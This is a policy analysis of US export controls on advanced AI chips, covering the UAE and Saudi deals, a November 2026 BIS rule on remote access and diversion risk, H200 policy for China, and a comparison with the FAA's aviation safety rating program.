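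A day later, the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*). This may be the same agreement under another name. The governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) mentions the supply of advanced semiconductors, data centers and investment, and praises the kingdom's land, energy and location. It sets no quantities, does not name China and contains no duty to guard the chips beyond a general reference to "shared security commitments".

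The crown prince raised the Saudi investment pledge to almost $1 trillion during the same visit. The White House listed the pledge alongside the AI memorandum but did not make either a condition of the other. It announced no Saudi equivalent of the Emirati promise of matching data centers.

Humain received its license on the same day as G42, for the same number of chips. Hours earlier, the company had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the license covered about 6% of its plan. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center that his company xAI would build with Humain. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes another project with AMD and Cisco, which would start at 100 megawatts and grow to one gigawatt.

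In August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system in Saudi Arabia with AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Two months later, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts of computing capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) says deployment would start in the last quarter of 2026 and continue with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

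These plans are far smaller than 600,000 chips. Licensing, money, electricity or Nvidia's order book could explain the lower numbers, but Humain has not said which. The July 2026 upgrade applied only to the UAE. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had received identical licenses in November 2025, but after the upgrade G42 could buy without a license and Humain could not.

### Two programs for other countries

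Most governments cannot pledge a trillion dollars. For them, the administration has two broader offers, neither of which sets a chip allowance.

The American AI Exports Program, under which Commerce announced "full-stack" packages in March 2026, originated in a July 2025 executive order. Companies apply to the program and name the countries they want to sell to. Those whose packages Commerce selects can get help with financing and priority in license reviews, but they must still comply with export controls. Because the applicants are companies, the program has no member countries. A foreign government cannot apply for a status, though it can make itself an attractive customer. In effect, it is asked to accept an AI system built largely from American parts.

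Pax Silica, by contrast, has member governments, which join by signing a declaration. It is a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and computing power. The UAE signed on 14 January 2026. The embassy's incomplete list of other members names Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands. Saudi Arabia is not among them.

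Five of the eight countries had been in the old top tier, and the UAE, Singapore and Israel had been in the middle one. Membership is some evidence of political alignment, but it does not give a country chips or protect it from controls, as Singapore found in November 2026.

### The deals beside the withdrawn rule

| | AI Diffusion Rule, middle tier | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Published: about 49,900 H100s per country, plus up to 320,000 per approved operator | Reported draft of 500,000 chips a year; no ceiling for listed companies since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain; no published total |
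| Security duties | Published list for approved operators | Promised in general terms; license conditions secret | Promised in general terms; license conditions secret |
| Investment in the United States | None required | Matching data centers; $1.4 trillion pledge | Pledge of almost $1 trillion |
| Ties with China | Limits on equipment, owners, staff and customers | G42's divestment from Huawei; G42 to become a US company or reapply | Protection from "foreign influence" |
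| Who checks | BIS, with site visits and accredited outside assessors | BIS, plus G42's voluntary monitoring | BIS |

The biggest change is in the third row. Under the rule, a middle-tier country could not get a larger quota by investing. But the UAE's promise to match each data center at home with an equal one in the United States resembles the rule's 50% limit on how much computing power American companies with universal status could keep abroad, because half of the combined capacity would be in the United States.

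The Emirati version is much easier to meet on paper. BIS could have counted a company's chips in Texas, but the UAE may "finance" a data center instead of building it, and the White House did not say how large a share counts. If an Emirati fund buys a tenth of a project that would have gone ahead anyway, it is unclear whether the whole project, a tenth of it or nothing counts toward the promise.

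The investment totals are even harder to check. The $1.4 trillion promised by the UAE, spread over ten years, comes to $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the country's annual economic output. The UAE may well invest a great deal, but the full amount is not assured.

The deals may have done more than the rule would have to separate one large company, G42, from China. G42 broke with Huawei because Washington could withhold something G42 badly wanted. But the break came under Biden, before the rule existed, and the rule would have required similar separation from every approved operator. The Saudi documents contain nothing as specific as G42's break with Huawei.

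The security conditions in the licenses for G42 and Humain cannot be compared with the rule's published list, and may be stricter or weaker. Microsoft describes the safeguards in its own 2025 licenses as "updated and stringent", but it is not a neutral judge.

### Better-fitting terms, or no standard at all

Supporters of the deals point out that negotiators can take into account differences between countries in size, wealth, electricity supply and relations with China, which uniform quotas ignored. The UAE has plenty of energy and capital, so negotiators could offer it far more chips and ask for far more in return.

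In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the November licenses as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". On this view, data centers full of American chips tie the Gulf to American companies and help those companies compete with Chinese AI in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued in May 2025 that the country whose network of partners grew fastest would win. An analyst in The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) described the change in US policy as one from "blanket restriction to managed diffusion".

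Deals also give Washington continuing leverage. A quota works somewhat like an entitlement, and a country that has already received its chips has less reason to keep to US conditions. With installments, BIS can withhold the next license if the last batch is diverted. The 2025 licenses and the deadline for G42 fit this pattern. The lifting of the ceiling in July 2026 fits it less well, because G42 can buy in bulk until April 2027 without seeking further approval.

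The argument against secret terms is that outsiders cannot judge the bargain. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked in May 2025 for "verifiable guardrails" before any further agreements. Congress, chip sellers and other governments would need to see the conditions to know whether they are verifiable. Under the old rule, an operator in the middle tier could at least read the requirements for its data center.

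The public numbers also weaken the claim that the deals were tailored to each country. By November 2025, G42 had cut its ties with Huawei, and its chief executive later spoke of more than two years spent building a record with American partners. Humain was only six months old. Yet the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for each company, on the same day and in the same sentence. The undisclosed conditions may differ, but the public terms look more like a single figure applied to two friendly countries than the result of two careful assessments.

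Investment in the United States also doesn't show how secure exported chips will be from diversion. A data center in Ohio does not make a reseller in Dubai less likely to send servers to Shenzhen. Investment may be reasonable to ask for, since the United States gains jobs and computing power, but it is a payment for access to chips. When a government improves its inspections and raises its investment pledge at the same time, and then receives chips, nobody can tell which of the two changes secured them.

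The July 2026 upgrade is the closest the deals have come to producing a standard. BIS put it in the regulations, named the companies and gave others a way to apply. A company in Dubai can find out whom to ask and when to expect an answer. Another Gulf government that wants the same treatment can read that the UAE controls its exports, hosts an American officer, invests heavily and helped in a war, but it cannot tell how much of this it would have to do itself.

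## Which countries need a license now, and on what ground?

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send the most powerful AI chips to countries in three of BIS's older lists (D:1, D:4 and D:5) and to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS added these five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Exporters need no license to send the chips to ordinary buyers in most other countries, as was the case before 2025.

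The new law is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, and BIS accepts comments on it until 19 January 2027. BIS issued it without prior notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The five governments may have heard about it privately, but they had no public opportunity to respond before BIS listed them.

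### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce that rule. It removes the worldwide license requirement, which leaves the country quotas with nothing to limit. It also removes the special classification for AI model weights, which ends the license requirement for sending them abroad.

Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster: the license exception that lets private companies receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, and BIS's claim of jurisdiction, which the rule extended, over foreign-made chips bound for any country. BIS needs that jurisdiction for its new list because most of the chips it wants to stop on their way to Malaysia or Brazil are made in Taiwan.

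For a buyer in Warsaw, the repeal makes the written law match again what BIS had been doing since May 2025. An exporter can send the buyer 2,000 H100s without a license and without the legal risk that remained until the repeal. For a buyer in Kazakhstan, a D:1 country, the 2023 license requirement applies again, with no looser rule alongside it.

### Five more countries

The license requirement for the five countries covers both shipments to them and transfers within them. If a distributor in Singapore resells a rack of servers to another company in Singapore, that sale needs a license too. A chip can change hands several times within a country before it leaves, and BIS would otherwise see only the first sale.

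BIS exempted companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in the United States. The exporter must report these shipments. Three companies building identical data centers outside Kuala Lumpur would fare as follows:

- An American company can buy its chips without a license.
- A Malaysian company needs a license.
- A German company also needs a license, although it could buy the same chips freely for a site in Frankfurt.

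The Malaysian company could also buy chips without a license for a site in Frankfurt, because Malaysia's listing covers only chips going to Malaysia. The headquarters test, by contrast, applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

American cloud companies are better off in Malaysia than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, because the new exemption has no equivalent of the 7% limit on universal status. Small local buyers are worse off, since a Malaysian university that wants eight H100s for its own use must now get a license, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule it could have bought up to 1,700 a year without one.

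The exemption makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more, or can punish them more easily. It is harder to explain as a judgment about the country, because an American data center in Johor relies on the same ports, customs officers and local contractors as its Malaysian neighbor. BIS must therefore think the main danger comes from who owns the chips, yet it doesn't distinguish between a German bank and an unknown reseller.

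The listing also affects companies that design chips. Under another rule from January 2025, factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a destination where AI chip exports need a license. A chip designer in Singapore that has its products made in Taiwan may find this more troublesome than the license requirement.

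Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the license requirement lets Washington approve or refuse each transaction with Brazil by its own criteria, and is not a general embargo. Queiroz expects it to affect the private data centers that Brazil is encouraging through a program called Redata, as well as the Brazilian government's planned purchase of a supercomputer, for which the government itself would have to apply to Washington.

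### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The rule's title refers to a different control, on remote access, which is the use of chips over a network by someone who never possesses them. That control applies to data centers in every country, including the United States' closest allies.

BIS had long held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s for use in Shanghai could therefore generally rent them in Johor.

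BIS has not declared that renting out a chip is an export. It controls the chips instead. An exporter now needs a license to send them to any data center if it knows that the center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. Significant means more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With the GB300, the threshold is 200 chips, fewer than three of the racks of 72 in which Nvidia sells them.

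This is small by the standards of frontier AI. Even at their full rated 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights:

10^26 ÷ (758 × 1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 66.7 million seconds

Without a license, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model or run a modest service, but not enough for what TikTok's owner, ByteDance, planned in Malaysia. The 628 megawatts there could power roughly 450,000 H100s, almost 600 times the threshold.

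BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers to stop companies from dividing a large cluster on paper. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that work as one to share resources, balance workloads and copy data. Ten unconnected data centers could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but a company could easily run copies of a finished model at all ten sites. BIS says it wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is less suited to limiting the running.

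The control continues after delivery. Suppose a German operator bought 1,000 H100s for European customers and now wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. Those 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP, so the operator needs a license first, even if it bought the chips secondhand or they are built into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

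Data centers that already supplied more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". In practice, an operator could lose its next delivery of chips, which may worry a growing cloud company more than a fine would.

Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Given the 2009 and 2014 opinions, an operator that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2025 had good reason to believe it was acting lawfully, provided it saw no sign of military or other prohibited uses.

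BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems" because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Online shops use these systems to choose which products to show a customer, and social media companies use them to choose posts. TikTok's video feed is one, so ByteDance could benefit a great deal. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exception therefore has to know what its customer is running, and BIS has to trust the operator's answer or find a way to check it.

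The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications under this control case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial it still applies to shipments of the newest chips to China. A Chinese company that wants 500 GB300s has little hope of receiving them in Shanghai, but a data center in Frankfurt can apply to rent it the same 500 without a presumption for or against approval. BIS said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with physical shipments, though for the newest chips it has reduced the difference in treatment without removing it.

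### The evidence against the five

BIS describes its ground for listing the five countries in two ways. In the summary of the rule, it writes that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". The first phrase compares countries, which requires some idea of what is normal. The second depends on how much risk Washington will accept, so a country's risk could become unacceptable without increasing.

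BIS gives no figures for either phrase. It could have published the number of failed end-use checks in each country, the value of seized shipments, or a comparison of chip imports with the capacity of local data centers. Perhaps it has such data and wants to protect its sources. The announcement accompanying the rule does not mention the five countries.

Other sources make a case for requiring licenses for Southeast Asia, including the Carnegie Endowment's account of smuggling there and the figures on data centers for ByteDance in Malaysia. Both make it understandable that BIS would want to see orders for Malaysia before the chips ship, though neither proves that the Malaysian government is careless.

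Brazil stands out because, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the rule gives no reason for listing it. The article suggests that the most likely reason is a project at Pecém, a port in the northeast where TikTok plans a data center.

If that guess is right, BIS was using "diversion" broadly, to include the use of chips in Pecém for a company with a Chinese parent, even though nobody would be smuggling them out of Brazil. The control on data centers already covers that situation worldwide, though a data center running TikTok's feed might qualify for the exception for recommender systems. Listing Brazil would let BIS review the chips even then. This reason would be coherent, but it would concern one building, and Brazilian hospitals and oil companies would need licenses because of it.

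It is just as hard to tell why BIS left other countries off the list. Carnegie had named India and Latin America as possible next routes for smugglers, but BIS listed Brazil and not India. BIS may have judged the risk lower in India, or it may never have compared the two countries. Critics have also suggested political reasons for the choice, which BIS cannot easily refute because it has not published an assessment.

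### The Megaspeed investigation

At least one case involving Singapore is public. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based there, bought Nvidia chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement about the company on 16 November, the day BIS released the new rule. They said they don't usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate reports.

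The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

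EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce suspended its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were known as of 11 November. The departments did not disclose what the inspection found or how many chips Megaspeed had bought, and they did not say that any had reached China.

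Johnson mentions press reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia had agreed on deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. At the price per H100 implied by Anthropic's comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, $12 billion would buy about 510,000 H100s, ten times the quota that rule gave to a whole country. Megaspeed probably bought newer and more expensive chips, so the real number would be smaller, but still very large for a single buyer that needed no license.

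Singapore has also investigated Megaspeed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police suspected false declarations over server purchases but found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed such offences. They issued a warning for inaccurate information about the executive's role. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue, as do talks between Singapore and Washington. Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and lawful.

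The best argument for listing Singapore is that a license requirement would have given BIS information about these sales a year or more earlier. Because exports to Singapore needed no license, BIS had to notice a suspicious pattern after the chips had been sold and then ask the seller for its records. With a license requirement, BIS would have seen the customer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose before each shipment, though it might still have approved the sales.

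The case is mixed evidence about Singapore's government. A large buyer operated there for some time before Nvidia, not the state, cut off its supply. But Singaporean officers took part in the American inspection, the kind of cooperation BIS praised when it upgraded the United Arab Emirates four months earlier. A rating of oversight would have had to give Singapore some credit for that. BIS instead rated the risk of diversion, which can be high even where the government cooperates, if companies there buy and resell a great many chips.

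The rule came out within days of a burst of publicity about Megaspeed, but work on it probably began earlier, since it runs to 132 pages and Wiley calls it "long-awaited". The publicity may still have hastened the rule or helped put Singapore on the list, though the public record does not show whether it did either.

The two departments also said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The departments did not break these cases down by country. If several involved shipments through Malaysia or Thailand, that would be real evidence for the list, and BIS could publish that evidence from court records without revealing secrets.

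### Getting on the list and getting off it

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, while four departments must agree before BIS approves a data center operator as a validated end user. A government that wants to stay off the list therefore has to convince very few people, but the rule's summary sets no level of risk at which the Secretary must or must not add a country.

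BIS added a warning for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says the Commerce Department will monitor them and consider several penalties:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

The third item could hurt a country far beyond AI, because BIS uses its Country Groups for many kinds of goods. A move into Group D can also affect exports of machine tools, sensors or laboratory equipment. A move into D:5 would go much further, because the headquarters test would then apply to every company based in the country, wherever it wanted to use its chips. BIS does not indicate which of these moves it has in mind.

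This warning comes closer than anything else in the rule to grading governments on their conduct, because a government can stop tolerating evasion but cannot change its location or the size of its port. However, "tolerate" could describe either a minister who ignores a smuggling ring or a government that has no law against renting computers to Chinese companies and sees no reason to pass one, since the rule being evaded is American. A government that wants to comply would need to know whether Washington expects inspections, prosecutions or a new domestic law.

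BIS explains in its summary how the Secretary can add a country to the list, but not how the five listed countries could get off it. It sets no target for reducing chip diversion and no date for a review. The five governments, like anyone else, can submit comments until 19 January, and BIS can amend the rule at any time.

The obvious precedent is the United Arab Emirates' move to a better group in July, but the reasons BIS gave went well beyond oversight, so Thailand could not be sure of the same result if it improved only its export controls.

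Individual companies have clearer options. A Thai cloud company can apply for a license and lower its risk by vetting its customers more carefully. It could also move its headquarters to the United States, since the exemption depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. G42, in Abu Dhabi, is under similar pressure to become American. Either company could escape its country's grade by becoming American, but that would not improve the country's oversight.

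### H200s for China

At the other end of the scale, BIS had already loosened its policy. In January 2026, it replaced the presumption of denial for some chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits admit the H200 and keep out the generation after it:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
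|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The second limit covers memory, which TPP leaves out.

Besides the conditions on domestic supply, testing and misuse, BIS capped the computing power of each product that a seller may send to China at half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could apply to send up to 200,000 to China.

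China stayed in D:5, and BIS did not claim that the risk of military use had fallen across the board. But the other countries in the group did not get the same treatment. License applications to export H200s to Haiti, for example, still face a presumption of denial. The rules for this class of chip are therefore now more lenient for China, the main target of the chip controls from the beginning, than for Haiti.

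Stranger still, the written law treated some large chip orders for Poland more strictly than the same orders for China for most of 2026, while the AI Diffusion Rule remained on the books. An order of 60,000 H200s for Poland would have exceeded the Polish quota and faced a policy of denial, while the same order for China would have received case-by-case review if it met the conditions. BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so no Polish buyer lost any chips, but nobody designing a scale of trust would have ranked China above Poland.

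One can defend the January rule even if China has become no more trustworthy. The H200 was already behind Nvidia's best products, and a government may reasonably let rivals buy older equipment while keeping the newest for itself and its allies. Washington might also prefer that Chinese companies depend on Nvidia instead of Huawei. And under case-by-case review, BIS could still refuse every application.

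These reasons all concern how to treat a particular chip at a particular time, and have little to do with how China handles diversion or oversight. An exporter can therefore no longer tell from a country's group how BIS will review an application, since BIS may treat countries in the same group differently. For the GB300, the old tiers still apply. Most countries need no license, a middle group needs one, and applications for the bottom group face a presumption of denial. For the H200, the exporter has to know which D:5 country is buying.

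### Ten countries over three years

The table shows the rules for an ordinary company that wants H100s or H200s for a data center in its own country. "Before 2025" means the controls in force from November 2023. For the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, the entry means about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year without a license, and larger orders within the country quota.

The AI Diffusion Rule put Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia in the same tier as the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Of the six, only Singapore and Malaysia are now worse off than before the rule. The other four are back in their earlier position, which in practice they never left.

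| Country | Before 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No license | Top tier: no limit after a certification | No license |
| Poland | No license | Middle tier | No license |
| Switzerland | No license | Middle tier | No license |
| India | No license | Middle tier | No license |
| Israel | No license, as a partner country, despite its place in Group D | Middle tier | No license |
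| Singapore | No license | Middle tier | License, because of diversion risk |
| Malaysia | No license | Middle tier | License, because of diversion risk |
| United Arab Emirates | License, presumption of approval | Middle tier | License, except for government agencies and listed companies |
| Kazakhstan | License, presumption of approval | Middle tier | License, as a D:1 country |
| China | License, presumption of denial | Bottom tier: license, presumption of denial | License, with case-by-case review up to the H200's class and a presumption of denial above it |

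## How does the FAA rate other countries' aviation oversight, and how close is the parallel?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates how well other governments supervise their airlines under its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) program. Category 1 means that a government's supervision meets international minimum standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. A government that the FAA marks down gets a written report, a meeting about each fault and the right to ask for another inspection, whereas a government that BIS lists for diversion risk cannot look up what it did wrong.

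### From a crash on Long Island to two grades

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The accident raised questions about who oversaw the foreign airlines that served American cities. An airline's home government is mainly responsible for that oversight, and the FAA had no regular way to find out whether it was being done.

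In mid-1991, the FAA began working on a method for assessing other countries' aviation oversight. According to the FAA's *Order 8430.24A*, the agency formally started the program on 24 August 1992, after trial visits to 12 countries.

The FAA only began publishing grades in September 1994, using a scale of three: acceptable, conditional and unacceptable. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a proposal for changing the program, reports that two-thirds of the first aviation authorities the agency assessed fell short of their duties under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation.

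In May 2000, the FAA merged the two lower grades. Both had meant that a country failed the standards, so the change made the list easier to read. The FAA still puts an asterisk next to a Category 2 country if none of its airlines served the United States at the time of the assessment. In 2024 it proposed dropping the asterisk.

### How an assessment works

The FAA usually assesses a country's aviation regulator when an airline from that country wants to fly to the United States or wants a US airline to code-share on its flights, meaning to sell seats on them under the US airline's own flight numbers. The foreign airline applies to the US Department of Transportation, which asks the FAA about the regulator. Kazakhstan completed a review in September 2026 ahead of possible flights to the United States (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Completes Key Aviation Safety Review Ahead of Potential US Flights*).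 Countries whose airlines have no such plans generally get no grade, so absence from the list is not a bad rating.

The FAA can also reassess a country that has already passed. A 2022 Federal Register notice describes the risk analysis it uses, at least once a year, to choose these countries. The factors include the time since the last assessment, bad results in international audits, inspections of the country's aircraft on the ground, complaints from other regulators, and inquiries from Congress. The FAA has more discretion in choosing which countries to assess than in assessing them.

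The inspectors apply standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. They use three annexes to the Chicago Convention, which cover the licensing of personnel, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency's overview, they check eight "critical elements" of a government's oversight:

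1. Aviation laws
2. Detailed operating regulations
3. An aviation authority with the necessary organization and functions
4. Qualified and trained technical staff
5. Guidance and tools for the inspectors
6. Procedures for licensing and certifying airlines and personnel
7. Continuing surveillance of those it has licensed
8. Resolution of the safety problems it finds

All eight concern the government. Under this program, the FAA does not evaluate individual airlines, airports, air traffic control or security. An airline can therefore be excellent even if its country is in Category 2. A Category 1 country can also have a careless airline, but the program assumes that a competent regulator will catch it.

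The visit typically takes a week. The team has a leader, inspectors for flight operations and maintenance, and a lawyer who specializes in international aviation. They work from a checklist that the FAA publishes and asks the foreign authority to fill in beforehand. The FAA normally makes a visit but is not required to. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) allows the agency to supplement its own findings with other reliable information, or to use that information instead of an assessment.

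The team then writes a report, which the FAA gives to the foreign authority and to other US officials. If the report lists failures, the FAA and the authority hold "final discussions". For each finding, they consider what the authority has done since the visit and mark the finding open or closed. They then sign a record of the result. A country needs to satisfy all eight elements for Category 1, and a single failure puts it in Category 2.

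The law has required much of this procedure since May 2024. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the FAA to consult the foreign government and to start final discussions within 90 days of notifying it of a failure. If that government doesn't correct the problem, the FAA must recommend what to do, name the country publicly and brief two committees of Congress. It must also use methods that make its assessments transparent and repeatable. The FAA may still act immediately if it sees a danger to travelers.

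The FAA does not publish its reports, so the public learns a country's grade but usually not the findings behind it. The country's government can check the case against it, but outsiders have to rely on what the FAA or that government discloses.

The FAA's most recent attempt to change the program, a 2022 policy, went too far for some of those affected. Under that policy, the FAA would freeze a country's flights to the United States at their current level when it notified the country of an upcoming reassessment, before inspectors had found any fault. After receiving questions about the policy, the FAA suspended it in August 2024 and returned to its 2013 rules. It proposed a milder version that would put an asterisk next to the Category 1 rating of a country awaiting reassessment. The asterisk would impose no restrictions, though some travelers might read it as a warning.

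### What Category 2 restricts

The FAA freezes a Category 2 country's airlines at their existing level of service to the United States and watches those flights more closely. An airline with 20 weekly flights can keep them but cannot add another or change its routes, and an airline that doesn't yet fly to the United States cannot start.

An airline from a Category 2 country can get around the freeze by "wet-leasing" aircraft, which come with a crew. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* allows new services with these aircraft if they belong to a properly supervised US airline, or to an airline from a Category 1 country that may fly to the United States. An Indian airline under the freeze could have opened a route to Chicago with a plane and crew from Lufthansa, since German inspectors would have been responsible for both.

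The FAA's documents are less clear about code-sharing. According to the overview, existing arrangements may continue at the level they had reached. But US airlines removed their codes from an Indian partner's flights right after India's downgrade, and an expert quoted by Business Standard said they were no longer allowed to put them there.

The grade has no direct effect on flights within the country or between it and countries other than the United States, and US airlines can keep flying there. Other governments decide for themselves whether to respond to the grade.

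### India in Category 2

India had been in Category 1 since August 1997. The FAA found serious gaps in March 2009 and warned of a downgrade, but India fixed enough of them to keep its rating after a visit in July 2010, the government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. India also created 427 additional senior posts at its regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, bringing the total to 574, according to another answer to the Lok Sabha.

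The next warning came from ICAO, which audits its members' aviation oversight. In December 2012 its auditors raised two "significant safety concerns" about India, one on flight operations and one on airworthiness. India fixed both to ICAO's satisfaction by August 2013, according to the Lok Sabha's *Safety Standards in Civil Aviation* (2014). But the audit had prompted the FAA to check India's oversight too, and FAA inspectors arrived a month later.

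| Date | Step | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | FAA audit | 31 raised |
| December 2013 | FAA returns to check the repairs | 24 closed, 7 open |
| 31 January 2014 | FAA puts India in Category 2 | |
| August 2014 | Indian government reports progress | 1 open, by its own count |
| December 2014 | Complete new audit | 12 raised |
| 30–31 March 2015 | Final discussions | India reports action on the 12 |
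| 8 April 2015 | India returns to Category 1 | |

The FAA found a shortage of flight operations inspectors, who check how airlines fly their aircraft and train their pilots, and this problem took the longest to fix. The FAA also found that airworthiness officers lacked the training to deal with different types of aircraft, according to the Deccan Herald's *Air safety hits rough weather*.

The Indian cabinet approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors on 20 January 2014, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *India's Civil Aviation Rating Dropped to Category 2* (2014), but the FAA still downgraded the country eleven days later. India expected to resolve all the problems by March. By August, however, it had appointed only 35 regular inspectors, of whom 14 had started work, according to the Lok Sabha's *Safety Audit of DGCA by FAA* (2014).

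The FAA was right not to count approved but unfilled inspector posts as inspectors. BIS appears to have been less strict in July 2026, when it gave the United Arab Emirates a better rating partly because of investments that the country had mostly pledged but not yet made.

The Indian government thought the downgrade was unfair. domain-b's *US to help India get back Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2014) reports its main argument, that ICAO put India's implementation of the standards at 79%, against a world average of 61%. The ministry added that India scored higher than the United States on legislation.

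A country cannot pass the FAA's assessment on a good average, because strong laws do not make up for missing inspectors. The ministry conceded a slight weakness in "organization" and had created the 75 posts to address it. Still, India had a point about consistency, because if a country so far above average could fail, some Category 1 countries might also have failed had the FAA sent a team that year. Outsiders cannot check this without the reports.

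The downgrade directly hurt two airlines. Air India had 21 weekly flights to the United States and Jet Airways had seven, according to The Daily Star's *US downgrades India aviation rating*, so India's airlines were capped at 28. United and American Airlines ended their code-sharing on Jet's flights, and Pillsbury warned that Air India's planned entry into the Star Alliance, a group of partner airlines, might be at risk. Air India joined that July, but US partners could not put their codes on its flights. Jet kept its code-share with Etihad of Abu Dhabi because no US airline was involved.

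Investors reacted fairly calmly, and Jet's shares closed 3.7% lower after the announcement, according to The Star's *US FAA downgrades India aviation rating* (2014). The airlines mainly lost growth, but the downgrade could have become much more expensive if it had lasted for years. It also hurt India's reputation. Analyst Kapil Kaul said the downgrade had led Europe's aviation safety agency to raise concerns too, according to Business Standard's *India's aviation safety rating upgraded by U.S. regulator*.

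The new audit in December 2014 covered all eight elements again. *Monthly Summary for the Month of March, 2015* (2015), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, summarizes the audit's 12 findings, which concerned flying schools, foreign maintenance companies, and the hiring and training of inspectors. So more than ten months after the downgrade, India still had not filled all the inspector posts.

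The US transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, announced the upgrade in New Delhi just over 14 months after the downgrade. In *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015), the U.S. Department of Transportation commended the Indian government for correcting the problems and gave no other reason for the upgrade. Kaul was less impressed and thought real change would require a technical professional to head the regulator.

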